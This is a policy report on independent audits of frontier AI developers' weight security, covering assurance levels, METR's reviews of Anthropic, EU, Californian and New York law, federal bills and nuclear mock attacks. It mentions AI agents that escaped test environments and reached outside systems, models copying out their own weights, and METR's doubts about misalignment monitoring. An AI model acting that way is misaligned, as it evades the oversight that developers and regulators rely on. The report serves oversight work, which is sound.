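Readers of a SOC 2 report can easily overestimate how much the accountants checked themselves. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed audits of frontier developers in which the auditor would also state how confident readers can be in the result. Brundage works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), and his co-authors come from more than 20 other organisations, including universities, think tanks and groups that test AI models. The audits would cover misuse of models, unintended behaviour, social harms such as emotional dependence, and information security, including protection against theft of the weights.

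Under the proposal, an auditor would compare a developer with its own claims and policies, the law and good practice in the industry. The proposal adds no security requirements of its own. Its four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, describe how sure the auditor is, whereas RAND's security levels describe how strong the defences are. An AAL-3 audit could therefore find, very reliably, that a developer's defences are weak and only at SL1.

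### Four levels of confidence

The costs and dates in the table are rough estimates that Brundage and colleagues made in January 2026. The dates for the two highest levels assume that large investments begin soon.

| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor can see | What the auditor takes on trust | When it might be practical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of a model, used from outside; written statements; key staff | Most of what the company says | Already |
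| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months; $1 million or more | Internal documents, samples of logs, past incidents, staff in several departments | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any system, decision or relevant employee, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
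| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything at AAL-3, plus hardware and sites inspected at short notice | That well-studied encryption is sound and nobody has found a wholly new way to cheat | Possibly late 2027 |

The 2026 proposal describes AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommends it as a minimum for every frontier developer. AAL-2 is its near-term goal for the leading companies.

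If a developer claimed that no single employee could copy the weights, an auditor working at AAL-1 would read the access policy, interview the head of security and collect a signed statement that every copy needs two people's approval. The auditor could also question the model, but its answers would not show who can copy the weights. The auditor could conclude only that nothing in the documents or interviews contradicted the claim. If engineers had been bypassing the rule for years with a shared password, the auditor would probably not find out.

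An AAL-2 auditor would inspect the permission settings on the weight stores, match a sample of log entries to approvals and ask engineers in several teams how they actually get access. The engineers would probably mention any shared password. The auditor could then conclude that no single account could copy the weights from the stores examined, and that staff had followed the rule in the sampled cases. But the auditor could still miss a copy on a research machine that nobody thought to list.

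It is easier to assume the company is honest here than for many safety claims, because the developer also wants to keep its weights from being stolen. However, the claim is about a disloyal employee, and that employee might be the administrator who gives the auditor the logs. An AAL-2 auditor could reduce this risk by comparing the same records from two systems with different administrators.

At AAL-3, the auditor could open any store without waiting for the company to offer it, receive an alert whenever a permission changed and read internal messages about security. The auditor would also track what the company's chips are doing, which is called compute accounting. This could reveal a hidden copy of the model in use, since running a model takes many chips. It would help much less against theft, because copying a file takes very little computing power. Brundage and colleagues give the example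 of someone carrying weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. The auditor could conclude that no account it knew of had been able to copy the weights alone at any time that year. That conclusion could still be wrong if a group of employees had tampered with the monitoring.

AAL-4 auditors would assume that the company was trying to fool them. Several separately chosen teams would use logs that reveal any later editing, visit data centres at short notice and take apart samples of hardware to look for tampering. Whistleblowers could earn rewards for reporting a theft. These measures would let the auditors support the claim even if managers and administrators had wanted to hide the truth. This level is modelled on the verification of arms control treaties and would probably need government involvement.

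Even at AAL-4, the claim covers only an employee acting alone. The biggest improvement for this claim probably comes between AAL-1 and AAL-2, because AAL-2 is the first level at which someone outside the company looks at the settings.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has carried out some of the first outside reviews of this kind. Brundage and colleagues, three of whom work at METR, count its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first AAL-1 audits. Their judgement is therefore not fully independent. Anthropic had argued that its models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own. According to *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, the company gave METR drafts with and without redactions, and published METR's review with its own report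 as practice for possible future obligations.

These reviews also offer two simple ways to handle documents that change or contain secrets. In March 2026, METR (2026) published separate reviews of two dated versions of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, and promised to update its opinion if changes in the final public version affected it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, the companies' redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions. A security auditor could do the same, so readers would know whether the redacted parts would have changed their minds.

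METR's most critical review was its October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. METR placed less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR was also not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk.

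The review did not cover weight theft, but it shows what access to secret material can add. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review also shows that a reviewer can agree with a company and still be far from certain.

METR was reassured mainly by tests of a Claude model's capabilities. An auditor reviewing weight security could not test a foreign intelligence service in the same way, so the argument for low risk would have to depend much more on the safeguards, which were the weaker part of the case here.

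### A secure product beside exposed weights

An audit can be accurate in every detail and still give readers the wrong idea about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. The kind that matters most for theft arises when a company's public product and its research systems are not equally secure.

For example, a developer might protect its public service with strong logins, request limits and abuse monitoring, while an old password still gives access to the cluster where it trains its next model. An auditor who tested only the public service would correctly report that it was secure, but a thief could still break into the cluster. OpenAI's published SOC 2 scope is a list of products, so an audit with that scope could miss such a cluster.

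Developers also have many more models than they sell. They keep copies saved partway through training, research versions and versions adapted for particular customers, sometimes in a customer's own data centre. An audit of the best-known model could miss all of these. To check the claim about copying, an auditor should start with a list of every file worth stealing, then search for files missing from the list.

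Separate controls can also fail in combination. Suppose the weight store requires two approvals for every copy, and a backup system copies every disk at night. If one engineer can restore a backup to another machine, that engineer can copy the weights alone, even though both systems work as intended. An auditor who examined each system separately could pass both.

Brundage and colleagues therefore want a lead auditor to consider the company as a whole, including its software, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. The hardware matters for preventing theft as well as for compute accounting, because a company that cannot say what a group of machines is doing may not know whether they hold weights.

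### When an audit opinion should expire

Brundage and colleagues want certificates to state the conditions under which they hold, so that audit results stay current. If a condition changed, the certificate would drop to a lower level or come up for review. A certificate for the claim about copying might hold only while the weights stay in three named stores, the same software enforces the approvals and nobody adds an emergency account. Anthropic's move into its own data centres would be a good reason to suspend such a certificate until an auditor had visited the centres.

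A company's general security and decision-making change slowly, so an in-depth assessment once or twice a year may be enough. A new training run or a security incident should prompt a separate review. Software should check permission settings continuously, since an administrator can change them in seconds.

Deciding which changes matter is difficult, and the field has not agreed on an answer. If every software update suspended the certificate, people would soon ignore the suspensions. But if the company decided for itself which changes to report, it could overlook one that made theft possible. For weights, a sensible starting point would be a short list, such as new storage sites, new ways to approve access and any increase in the number of accounts that can copy the weights.

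Continuous monitoring also adds an outbound connection to the systems that hold the weights. One solution is a data diode, which lets data travel in only one direction. It could send auditors a small, agreed set of facts, such as the number of accounts able to copy the weights, without giving an attacker a way to send commands back. If the diode were limited to 1,000 bits a second, copying one terabyte out through it would take about 250 years.

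A company could also let auditors work permanently in its offices, with at least as much access to information as ordinary employees. Regulators already station staff at large banks and nuclear plants. Brundage and colleagues suggest the idea for AI but give no example of a developer that has done it voluntarily. An embedded auditor would be more likely than a visitor to hear about shared passwords and temporary exceptions that became permanent. But the auditor might grow too friendly with the staff to report them, so the auditing organisation would need to replace its people regularly. It should also choose them itself, because a developer that can remove critical auditors is under little pressure from them.

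Under the proposal, the company's board and relevant executives would receive the full audit report, as would regulators in some cases. The public would get a summary, and the auditor would confirm that it was fair. If the company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would treat the refusal as evidence against it, as financial auditors do. A bad report would carry no penalty unless a law, contract or customer imposed one. The authors hope that insurers and government buyers will press developers to take part.

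### Which tests are missing

The assurance levels do not give an auditor a detailed list of tests. *AI Security Priorities*, the July 2026 agenda by the security company Irregular, RAND and others, calls this a major gap. Many organisations have published standards for AI security, but auditors and regulators lack practical ways to check whether a developer meets them. The agenda ranks developing these methods seventh in importance among its priorities for AI security.

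For the ranking, the researchers used five interviews to help draw up a list of 60 possible projects. At a workshop, 14 experts (seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society) added more ideas and scored each project from 1 to 5 for importance. The researchers converted the scores to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging them, so a single 5 counted as much as ten 4s. Auditing averaged 36.83 and came eighth, but moved up to seventh when the researchers merged two projects above it.

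This ranking could easily have been different. The published average and spread are consistent with 12 scorers giving auditing four 5s, four 4s, two 3s and two 2s. If those were the scores and one of the 5s had been a 4, the average would have fallen to about 29 and auditing would have dropped out of the top ten. The result is good evidence that several experts consider the subject very important, but it does little to show that auditing belongs exactly seventh.

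Auditing also came second for cost-effectiveness. The researchers divided each project's importance by the effort it would take, as estimated by seven other experts, and by one more than the number of existing projects they had found. This formula favours neglected areas, and it may overrate auditing because the researchers could count only public work, and security companies often keep their methods private.

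Irregular sells security assessments and audits to frontier developers and governments. The agenda discloses that Irregular could profit from the recommendations, that two of its co-founders are among the authors, and that its researchers helped design the interviews and workshop. RAND gave this disclosure to independent reviewers and asked them to look for bias. Irregular's interest may have influenced which projects were listed and how the researchers worded them, but the workshop's experts gave the importance scores. The practical gap in testing methods is also evident without the ranking, for example in the open questions of the draft SL5 standard.

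The agenda proposes seven projects:

- red-team tests led by governments, which can use secret intelligence about real attackers
- "purple-team" exercises, in which attackers and defenders work together and fix problems as they find them
- continuous checks that controls still work
- standard audit procedures, including rules for sampling, interviews and technical tests
- software that automates parts of an audit, such as checking who can access the weights
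- rules on auditors' qualifications and independence
- research into whether audits work

The last of these, testing whether different auditors reach the same conclusion about the same company and whether companies with good results suffer fewer incidents, may be the most valuable. Nobody has shown this convincingly even for ISO 27001, which is much older. With so few frontier developers, it would take a very long time to learn anything from counting thefts. A faster method would be to plant known weaknesses in a test system, have several audit teams examine it separately and count how many each team finds.

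Purple-team exercises are good for improving defences but less useful for measuring them, because defenders who know an attack is coming will watch more carefully than usual. An auditor who wants to know how quickly the company would notice a theft still needs a surprise test.

### Auditors as a route for theft

Every auditor with access to a developer's systems is another person whom a thief could bribe, deceive or hack. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the British defence and security think tank RUSI, examines this danger. It draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and rates read access to a model's internals, including its weights, as high risk for theft, meaning that theft would be much harder without such access. The ratings are rough expert judgements. Google, which has an interest in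 how much access outsiders get, supported the project.

The RUSI study concerns people who test how models behave, and some of those tests require the weights. Security auditors rarely need the weights because they can try to steal a dummy file instead. Suppose 20 employees can copy the weights and the company is 98% sure that each is loyal, as in Nevo's example. The chance that at least one is disloyal is about 33%. Giving three equally trusted auditors the same access would raise that chance to about 37%. If the auditors instead used dummy files and persuaded the company to remove five unnecessary accounts, the chance would fall to about 26%.

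Security auditors do need other sensitive access. Hurel and colleagues rate access to computing infrastructure as medium risk for theft but high risk for stolen login details, and consider it the hardest kind of access to detect and withdraw. Audit notes could also help a thief. A list of unfixed weaknesses near the weights would save months of work, and an audit firm's network may be easier to enter than the developer's.

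Hurel and colleagues recommend limiting these risks with accounts that expire automatically, recorded sessions, systems that prevent evaluators from exporting data, and a check of the evaluators' own security before they start. Brundage and colleagues add that auditors can read the most sensitive material at the company's offices and divide it among themselves. Dividing it too finely would make it harder to notice a weakness like the one in the backup example, so the lead auditor still has to understand the whole route to the weights.

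These precautions make the objection manageable for most security audits. The objection is stronger for audits at the two highest levels, where outsiders would have broad access for years. Researchers working with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested software that lets evaluators examine a model without either side seeing the other's secrets, but so far only on small models outside normal service.

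### Who pays the auditor

As with SOC 2, a developer that pays its auditor can replace it. The developer also controls access, so even an unpaid reviewer may worry that harsh criticism will prevent a future review. Brundage and colleagues accept both concerns and cite Enron, the American energy company whose collapse exposed serious failures in financial auditing.

The 2026 proposal recommends that lead auditors own no shares in the companies they audit, and that people wait before moving between an audit firm and a developer. It also recommends that audit firms avoid depending heavily on one client. In other fields, a client that supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees can threaten its independence. Staying below those levels would be hard with so few frontier developers. A firm that audited six of them for equal fees, and did no other work, would earn about 17% of its income from each.

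Insurers, a fund run by a regulator or a levy on the whole industry could pay instead. Brundage and colleagues think insurers deserve particular attention because they lose money if they misjudge a risk. But an insurer cares mainly about losses it has agreed to cover. If a thief used stolen weights to attack people who had no connection with the developer, the policy might cover little of the harm, and the insurer would have less reason to pay for a thorough audit. Brundage and colleagues found little evidence about which arrangement works best and don't recommend any of them, but they wanted to see progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026.

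The proposal also includes a body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. It could send a second team to repeat an audit with the same access and compare the results. This would help no matter who pays the auditor, since an auditor who expects a repeat has reason not to overlook an exposed store of model weights. The inspectors would need the power to withdraw an auditor's licence, and the developer would have to let the second team in.

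### Who can do the work

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety testing of frontier AI. Many other experts own shares in the developers. If governments required in-depth audits of every developer immediately, audit firms might hire people who did not understand the systems, or rush the work. Some good auditors might refuse the riskiest clients, since a lawsuit could cost far more than the fee.

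The shortage of auditors is probably less severe for weight security than for misalignment. Many firms already test networks, buildings and login systems, and a tester does not need to understand how a language model reasons to check whether a single engineer can restore a backup. A lead auditor could combine such a firm with a few specialists in AI infrastructure. Brundage and colleagues also suggest training academic researchers, accrediting auditors by speciality and giving those who follow good practice some legal protection.

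People who can imitate a major intelligence service would be much harder to find. RAND's SL4 benchmark calls for testers with experience of such services, and many people with that experience work for governments or must keep their methods secret. The government-led tests that *AI Security Priorities* proposes could help, because officials could use those methods without teaching them to a private firm. But the developer would have to let a government into its most sensitive systems, and the public might learn little about what the testers had tried.

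## Laws on weight security in the EU and the United States

The audits that Brundage and colleagues proposed are voluntary, but protecting model weights is now partly a legal duty. The EU requires developers of the most capable models to secure their weights. California requires large developers to publish how they secure theirs, and New York will do the same from January 2027. None of these laws requires routine outside audits of weight security.

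### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model "with systemic risk" to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. It does not define "adequate", so developers mostly rely on a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, published the final version on 10 July 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025).

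The Code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the signatories the Commission listed in August 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers weight theft, and Meta refused to sign.

The Code's text, republished in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, has each developer set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers its defences are meant to stop. The goal must include insiders and outside groups that do not work for a state. The Code describes such a group almost exactly as RAND describes an outside attacker in its OC3 class, except that it gives the budget in euros. The developer must add any other attackers it expects, given what its models can do. It makes that judgement itself, so it could leave out major intelligence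 services if it was prepared to defend the omission.

The definition of insiders covers senior managers, senior researchers, spies who have been hired as staff, and even a model that copies its own weights out. Anthropic's ASL-3 claim excludes staff who can get access to systems that process the weights, so on a plain reading the company could not reuse that claim unchanged as its Security Goal. An auditor should ask to see both the claim and the Security Goal, and find out which one the controls were built to meet.

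A model is exempt if the weights of a more capable model are freely downloadable. This is sensible, since a thief could download the better model instead. For every other model, the duty lasts until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. It therefore covers models still in training, which a SOC 2 report on a company's products could leave out.

### The measures in the Code

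The Code lists security measures that signatories should put in place, including:

- a register of every device and location where the weights are stored
- encryption of the weights in storage and in transit
- alerts when someone copies weights to a device the company does not manage
- a check at least every six months on which people and programs can access the weights
- limits on how fast data can leave through interfaces that reach the weights
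- background checks on staff who could read or change the weights
- regular inspections of data centres for unauthorised people or devices

A developer can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but it has to justify the change to the AI Office.

Many of these measures resemble RAND's benchmark for SL3, but the Code is vaguer. RAND would let no more than 20 people copy the weights. Under the Code, developers are to limit the number of people with the least restricted access, but there is no set figure, so a company that gave 500 people such access could claim to comply. The AI Office could object, but an outside auditor would have no number to check against.

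### When the Code requires an outside review

Under the Code, developers should have regular independent security reviews "if internal expertise is inadequate". The developer decides whether its own expertise is adequate, and a company with a large security team will probably decide it is. The Code also calls for frequent red-teaming and periodic tests of staff integrity, but does not require outsiders to carry them out.

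The rule for testing model behavior is stricter. It requires outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already accepted as safe, or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. A similar rule for weight security would have been easier to follow, because many firms already test the security of networks and buildings.

Before putting a model on the EU market, a signatory writes a Model Report that describes its Security Goal, all its security measures and how far they match guidance such as RAND's. The report must include any available findings from outside security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows. The AI Office receives the report with only the redactions that national security law requires, while the public gets at most a summary. Signatories usually have to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

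This arrangement lets someone outside the company read the details without making them public, which would help thieves. However, it puts descriptions of several developers' defences in one office, and these would be useful to a spy. The report is the company's own account, so the AI Office can notice that it omits a control but can't tell from it whether a control works.

### The AI Office's powers

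The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

Three weeks later the office sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests covered weight theft. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing the model (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). She did not name the companies. If a company fails to answer, the Commission can send a further request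 and then fine it.

The AI Office can demand documents, which could include access logs and the results of red-team exercises. It can also evaluate a model through the developer's interfaces or other technical means, including source code. This access is more useful for testing what a model will do than for checking physical security, such as whether a visitor can enter a server room. A separate EU law requires some banks to undergo simulated attacks, but the AI Act has no equivalent requirement.

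The office's evaluation unit is also small, with 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed it would apply to 5 to 15 developers. The unit would then have about two to seven people per developer, who have to cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control as well as theft.

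The office could open its first formal cases in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026). The cases would concern AI agents that escaped from test environments and reached other organisations' systems. Nobody stole weights in those incidents, but the cases should show how hard the office is willing to press a developer for evidence.

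### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Most of its duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks that describes, among other things, its "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" from transfer or modification by insiders or outsiders, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The company must update the framework at least once a year and can redact details if disclosing them would weaken its security.

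SB 53 sets no minimum level of protection. A company that published weak practices and followed them would comply with this part of the law. Promising more increases a company's legal risk, because failing to follow its own framework is a violation. The law therefore gives lawyers a reason to prefer a vague promise that an auditor or state official cannot check, such as "strict access controls", to a checkable one, such as a statement that two people approve every copy.

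The framework must also cover the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53 Creating New Requirements for Developers*. The company must describe what it does, but the law does not require it to hire third-party assessors.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes how the amendments aligned the act with California's law. For weight security, the main difference between the two laws may be the regulator. New York's act will be administered by a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which can also write rules under it. The department has regulated cybersecurity at banks and insurers for almost a decade, so its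 staff are used to asking for evidence. They could ask developers for more detail about weight security, though a rule that brought back a compulsory audit might be challenged in court.

| Question | EU AI Act and Code | California's SB 53 | New York's amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | The Act sets a general duty, and the Code lists measures | The company, in its framework | The company, in its framework, subject to state rules |
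| Which attacker does it assume? | Insiders, non-state groups like RAND's OC3, and others the company expects | None in particular | None in particular |
| Who tests? | The company, with outside reviewers if its own expertise is inadequate | Whoever the company chooses, if anyone | Whoever the company chooses, if anyone |
| What do they test? | Network and physical access, public-facing software and staff integrity | The law does not specify | The law does not specify |
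| Who sees the result? | The AI Office sees the Model Report, and the public may see a summary | Anyone can read the framework, with redactions | Anyone can read the framework, with redactions |
| What follows a failure? | Orders to fix problems, limits on sale, or fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | A civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | A civil penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |

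For a company with annual turnover of $20 billion, the maximum EU fine would be $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum of $1 million for one violation. California's fine would cost such a company less than employing a good security team. The embarrassment of a public lawsuit might be a stronger deterrent than the fine.

Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three states' laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

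### How the audit duty disappeared

In 2024, California came close to requiring yearly audits. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have needed reasonable technical and physical protection against theft, including by "advanced persistent threats", skilled attackers who stay hidden in a network for a long time. From 2026, each developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance. The auditor would have seen unredacted documents, assessed the developer's internal controls and listed any violations. The developer would have had to publish a redacted report and show the full one to the state's attorney general on request.

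Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. His main objection was that it singled out large, expensive models regardless of how people used them, so the veto is little evidence for or against auditing. He then appointed a group of experts, whose report strongly emphasized transparency and reporting, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

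In July 2025, Wiener's next bill, SB 53, still required a yearly outside audit, but only from 2030. The legislature removed the requirement that September. The California Legislature's analysis of the final amendments lists duties to publish frameworks, disclose information about models and report incidents. When Newsom signed the bill, the Office of the Governor of California (2025) quoted a statement that it moved the state towards the "trust but verify" principles in the experts' report, but on weight security the law relies more on developers' own statements than on outside checks.

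Similarly, New York's amended RAISE Act doesn't require an independent audit, although Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* lists a yearly one, with a published summary, among the act's duties. In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews says pressure from the technology industry led to the cuts in developers' duties, although the bill's sponsors wanted stronger rules.

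There are reasonable arguments for not requiring security audits by law. There are few agreed tests or qualified auditors, and auditors need access to sensitive information. If audits were mandatory, companies might also hire the cheapest firm that satisfies the law.

Without audits, a government has to rely mainly on what a company says about its own security. Voluntary audits appeal most to companies that expect to do well in them. The shortage of auditors is partly due to low demand, because security firms have little reason to train specialists for audits that companies don't have to buy.

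The 2030 start date in the earlier version of SB 53 was a good answer to the shortage. It would have given firms more than four years to hire people and develop tests, and the legislature could have brought the date forward or dropped the duty if the first voluntary audits went badly. Without the clause, firms have no date to prepare for. A late audit duty would still have been better than none, even though four years is a long time in AI.

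### Federal proposals

A bipartisan group introduced the original FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives in July 2026. The bill included independent audits. It also aimed to replace differing state rules with national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Lori Trahan, one of its Democratic cosponsors, has since produced a revised version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) compares her version with two other proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

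| Proposal | Who would test | What the government could require |
|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards, but it could block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Models that meet government safety standards before release |

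The testing that Hashim and colleagues describe mainly assesses what models can do rather than who can copy their weights. Any of these bills could guard against theft only if the regulator required testers to check weight security and to have the skills to do so.

The SAFE AI Act could help even without such a rule, because evaluators working in a developer's offices might notice poor security by chance. Under the draft, they would test models before internal use as well as before release, so they would also see unreleased models.

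None of the three proposals is law. The SAFE AI Act is still a draft and has one Republican backer. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. Any bill that Congress does not pass before new members take their seats in January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The White House may act sooner. According to Hashim and colleagues, its SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. If those audits cover weight security, they could do more to protect weights in 2027 than any of the bills.

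### A developer that ignores its own framework

Suppose a developer's published framework requires two people to approve every copy of the weights. For the past year, a group of engineers has used a shared password that lets any of them copy the weights without anyone else's approval. Nobody has stolen anything, and the head of security does not know about the password.

In the EU, the AI Office would have the company's promise in the Model Report. It could ask for a year of storage logs and approval records and compare them to find copies made without approval. But it would need a reason to check this control at this company, which an engineer could provide through the office's whistleblower tool. If an outside reviewer had already found the password, the Model Report should include the reviewer's findings. The office could then fine the company. It could also fine a company for giving a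 misleading answer to its questions.

California's attorney general could sue the company for breaking its own framework. SB 53 doesn't provide for routine inspections, so the attorney general would probably depend on a tip. The law's special whistleblower protections cover employees whose job is to deal with the risk of serious incidents, so a researcher who happened to know the password might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

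From January 2027, New York's new office could ask the company about its framework, and the state's attorney general could seek a penalty. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* notes that the RAISE Act prohibits materially false or misleading statements in the required documents. The company's claim about two approvals was false, although the head of security believed it.

The differences would be greater if someone used the password to steal the weights. Under the Code, the company would normally have five days after learning of the theft to tell the AI Office, even if no one had been hurt. California's law counts a theft of weights as a reportable incident only if it results in death or injury. If a competitor stole the weights and used them to improve its own products, the company might never have to tell the state.

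An auditor under SB 1047 would have inspected the developer every year, even without a tip, and could have found the unapproved copies by comparing the storage logs with the approval records.

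## Mock attacks on nuclear power plants

US law requires a mock armed attack on every nuclear power plant at least once every three years, but it doesn't require anyone to test an AI developer's security by attempting a theft. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses the plants, has run the mock attacks, called "force-on-force" exercises, since 1991. Trained attackers try to get past the guards and reach equipment whose destruction could release radiation. In April 2026, the NRC decided that the plants should run the exercises themselves after 2028.

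### The attacker a plant must defeat

The NRC has a document called the design basis threat, which describes the characteristics, equipment and tactics of the attackers that plants are legally required to defend against. RAND's attacker classes serve a similar purpose but are not legally binding. The NRC bases the threat on assessments of terrorists' methods and keeps the details secret. It revised the threat in 2007 to include attackers who split into several teams and enter from several points, according to the Congressional Research Service (2012).

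Nuclear power plants have to defend against sabotage, and two factories that process highly enriched uranium, in Virginia and Tennessee, also have to prevent theft. Federal rules do not require a plant to defend against an enemy of the United States, such as a foreign government, so a plant can pass every test without being able to stop a military attack.

### One exercise, step by step

The exercises are part of a wider programme in which inspectors also check access control, staff vetting, guard training, alarms and cybersecurity. A background paper by the NRC describes how its inspectors have run an exercise:

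1. In the planning week, they tour the site, study the plant's defence plan and run drills on a tabletop. They then design attacks that probe its weak points, with advice from serving members of the US special forces.
2. Over the next two weeks, the mock attackers write and rehearse a detailed plan. The plant prepares instructions for the exercise's controllers, and it can object that a scenario is unrealistic or goes beyond the design basis threat.
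3. In the exercise week, one set of guards keeps protecting the plant while a second set fights the mock attackers with laser equipment and blanks.
4. Afterwards, the plant's staff review their own performance. The inspectors judge the result and check that the plant has recorded any weaknesses for repair.

The attackers try to disable a "target set", the smallest combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or expose spent fuel. The NRC has called an exercise ineffective if they disable the whole set, marginal if they disable only part of it before the guards stop them, and indeterminate if something artificial, such as a controller's mistake, spoils the result.

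### Results since the 1990s

Mock attacks in the 1990s exposed significant weaknesses at nearly half of the plants tested. In 2014, the guards failed in only one of 23 exercises, according to POWER's *security force*. NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* counts 33 exercises in 2025, including two at a fuel factory. Thirty were effective, one was marginal and two were ineffective. Eight exercises were ineffective between 2018 and 2025, with no more than two in any year.

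Some of the improvement is probably real, since plants added guards and barriers after the attacks of September 2001, and the NRC made the assumed attacker stronger. But the NRC also changed the mock attackers and the grading, so the failure rates are not directly comparable.

A single exercise is also weak evidence of how secure a plant is. Guards who would lose one attack in five would still pass one exercise 80% of the time and both of two exercises 64% of the time.

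The exercises are more useful for finding specific weaknesses. NRC staff wrote in 2026 that the exercises still reveal problems that are hard to see in security plans, even at plants that have been through several. For example, inspectors have advised plants on how guards should move and identify targets to avoid shooting one another, a risk that an auditor would be unlikely to notice by reading documents.

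Cybersecurity accounted for 41 of the 61 security findings at power plants in 2025, while force-on-force inspections accounted for five. The NRC rated 59 of the 61 as having very low significance. Total findings at plants and fuel factories fell by 48% from 2024, but this is weak evidence of better security because the NRC told inspectors in June 2025 to check only the minimum number of samples unless a plant performed poorly.

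### Failures and secrecy

Plants have faced mild consequences for losing an exercise. All eight ineffective exercises led to findings in the lowest category, which require no further action by the NRC once the plant has corrected the problem. More serious security failings can lead to extra inspections, fines or an order to shut down the plant.

The NRC gives Congress a public report and a classified one. The public report gives the number of exercises with each result but does not describe the weaknesses. The NRC also keeps the exercise schedule secret from the public, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants*. A regulator could publish similar totals for tests of weight security, but there are so few frontier developers that readers might be able to guess which company had failed. The regulator might therefore have to combine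 several years of results.

### Unrealistic tests and conflicts of interest

In 2003, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the exercises as unrealistic. Plants knew the dates in advance and sometimes used more guards than on a normal day. The attackers had no training in terrorist tactics, and participants carried rubber guns. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections* adds that the attackers often included guards from the plant.

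The NRC had already begun to redesign the programme. From late 2004, it used attackers trained to its own standards and tested each plant every three years instead of about every eight. Laser equipment replaced the rubber guns. The NRC still gives plants advance notice, because they need time to staff two sets of guards and keep everyone safe. This is a good reason, since guards who mistook a surprise exercise for a real attack could kill someone. But the results therefore show how well a plant can defend itself when it is prepared.

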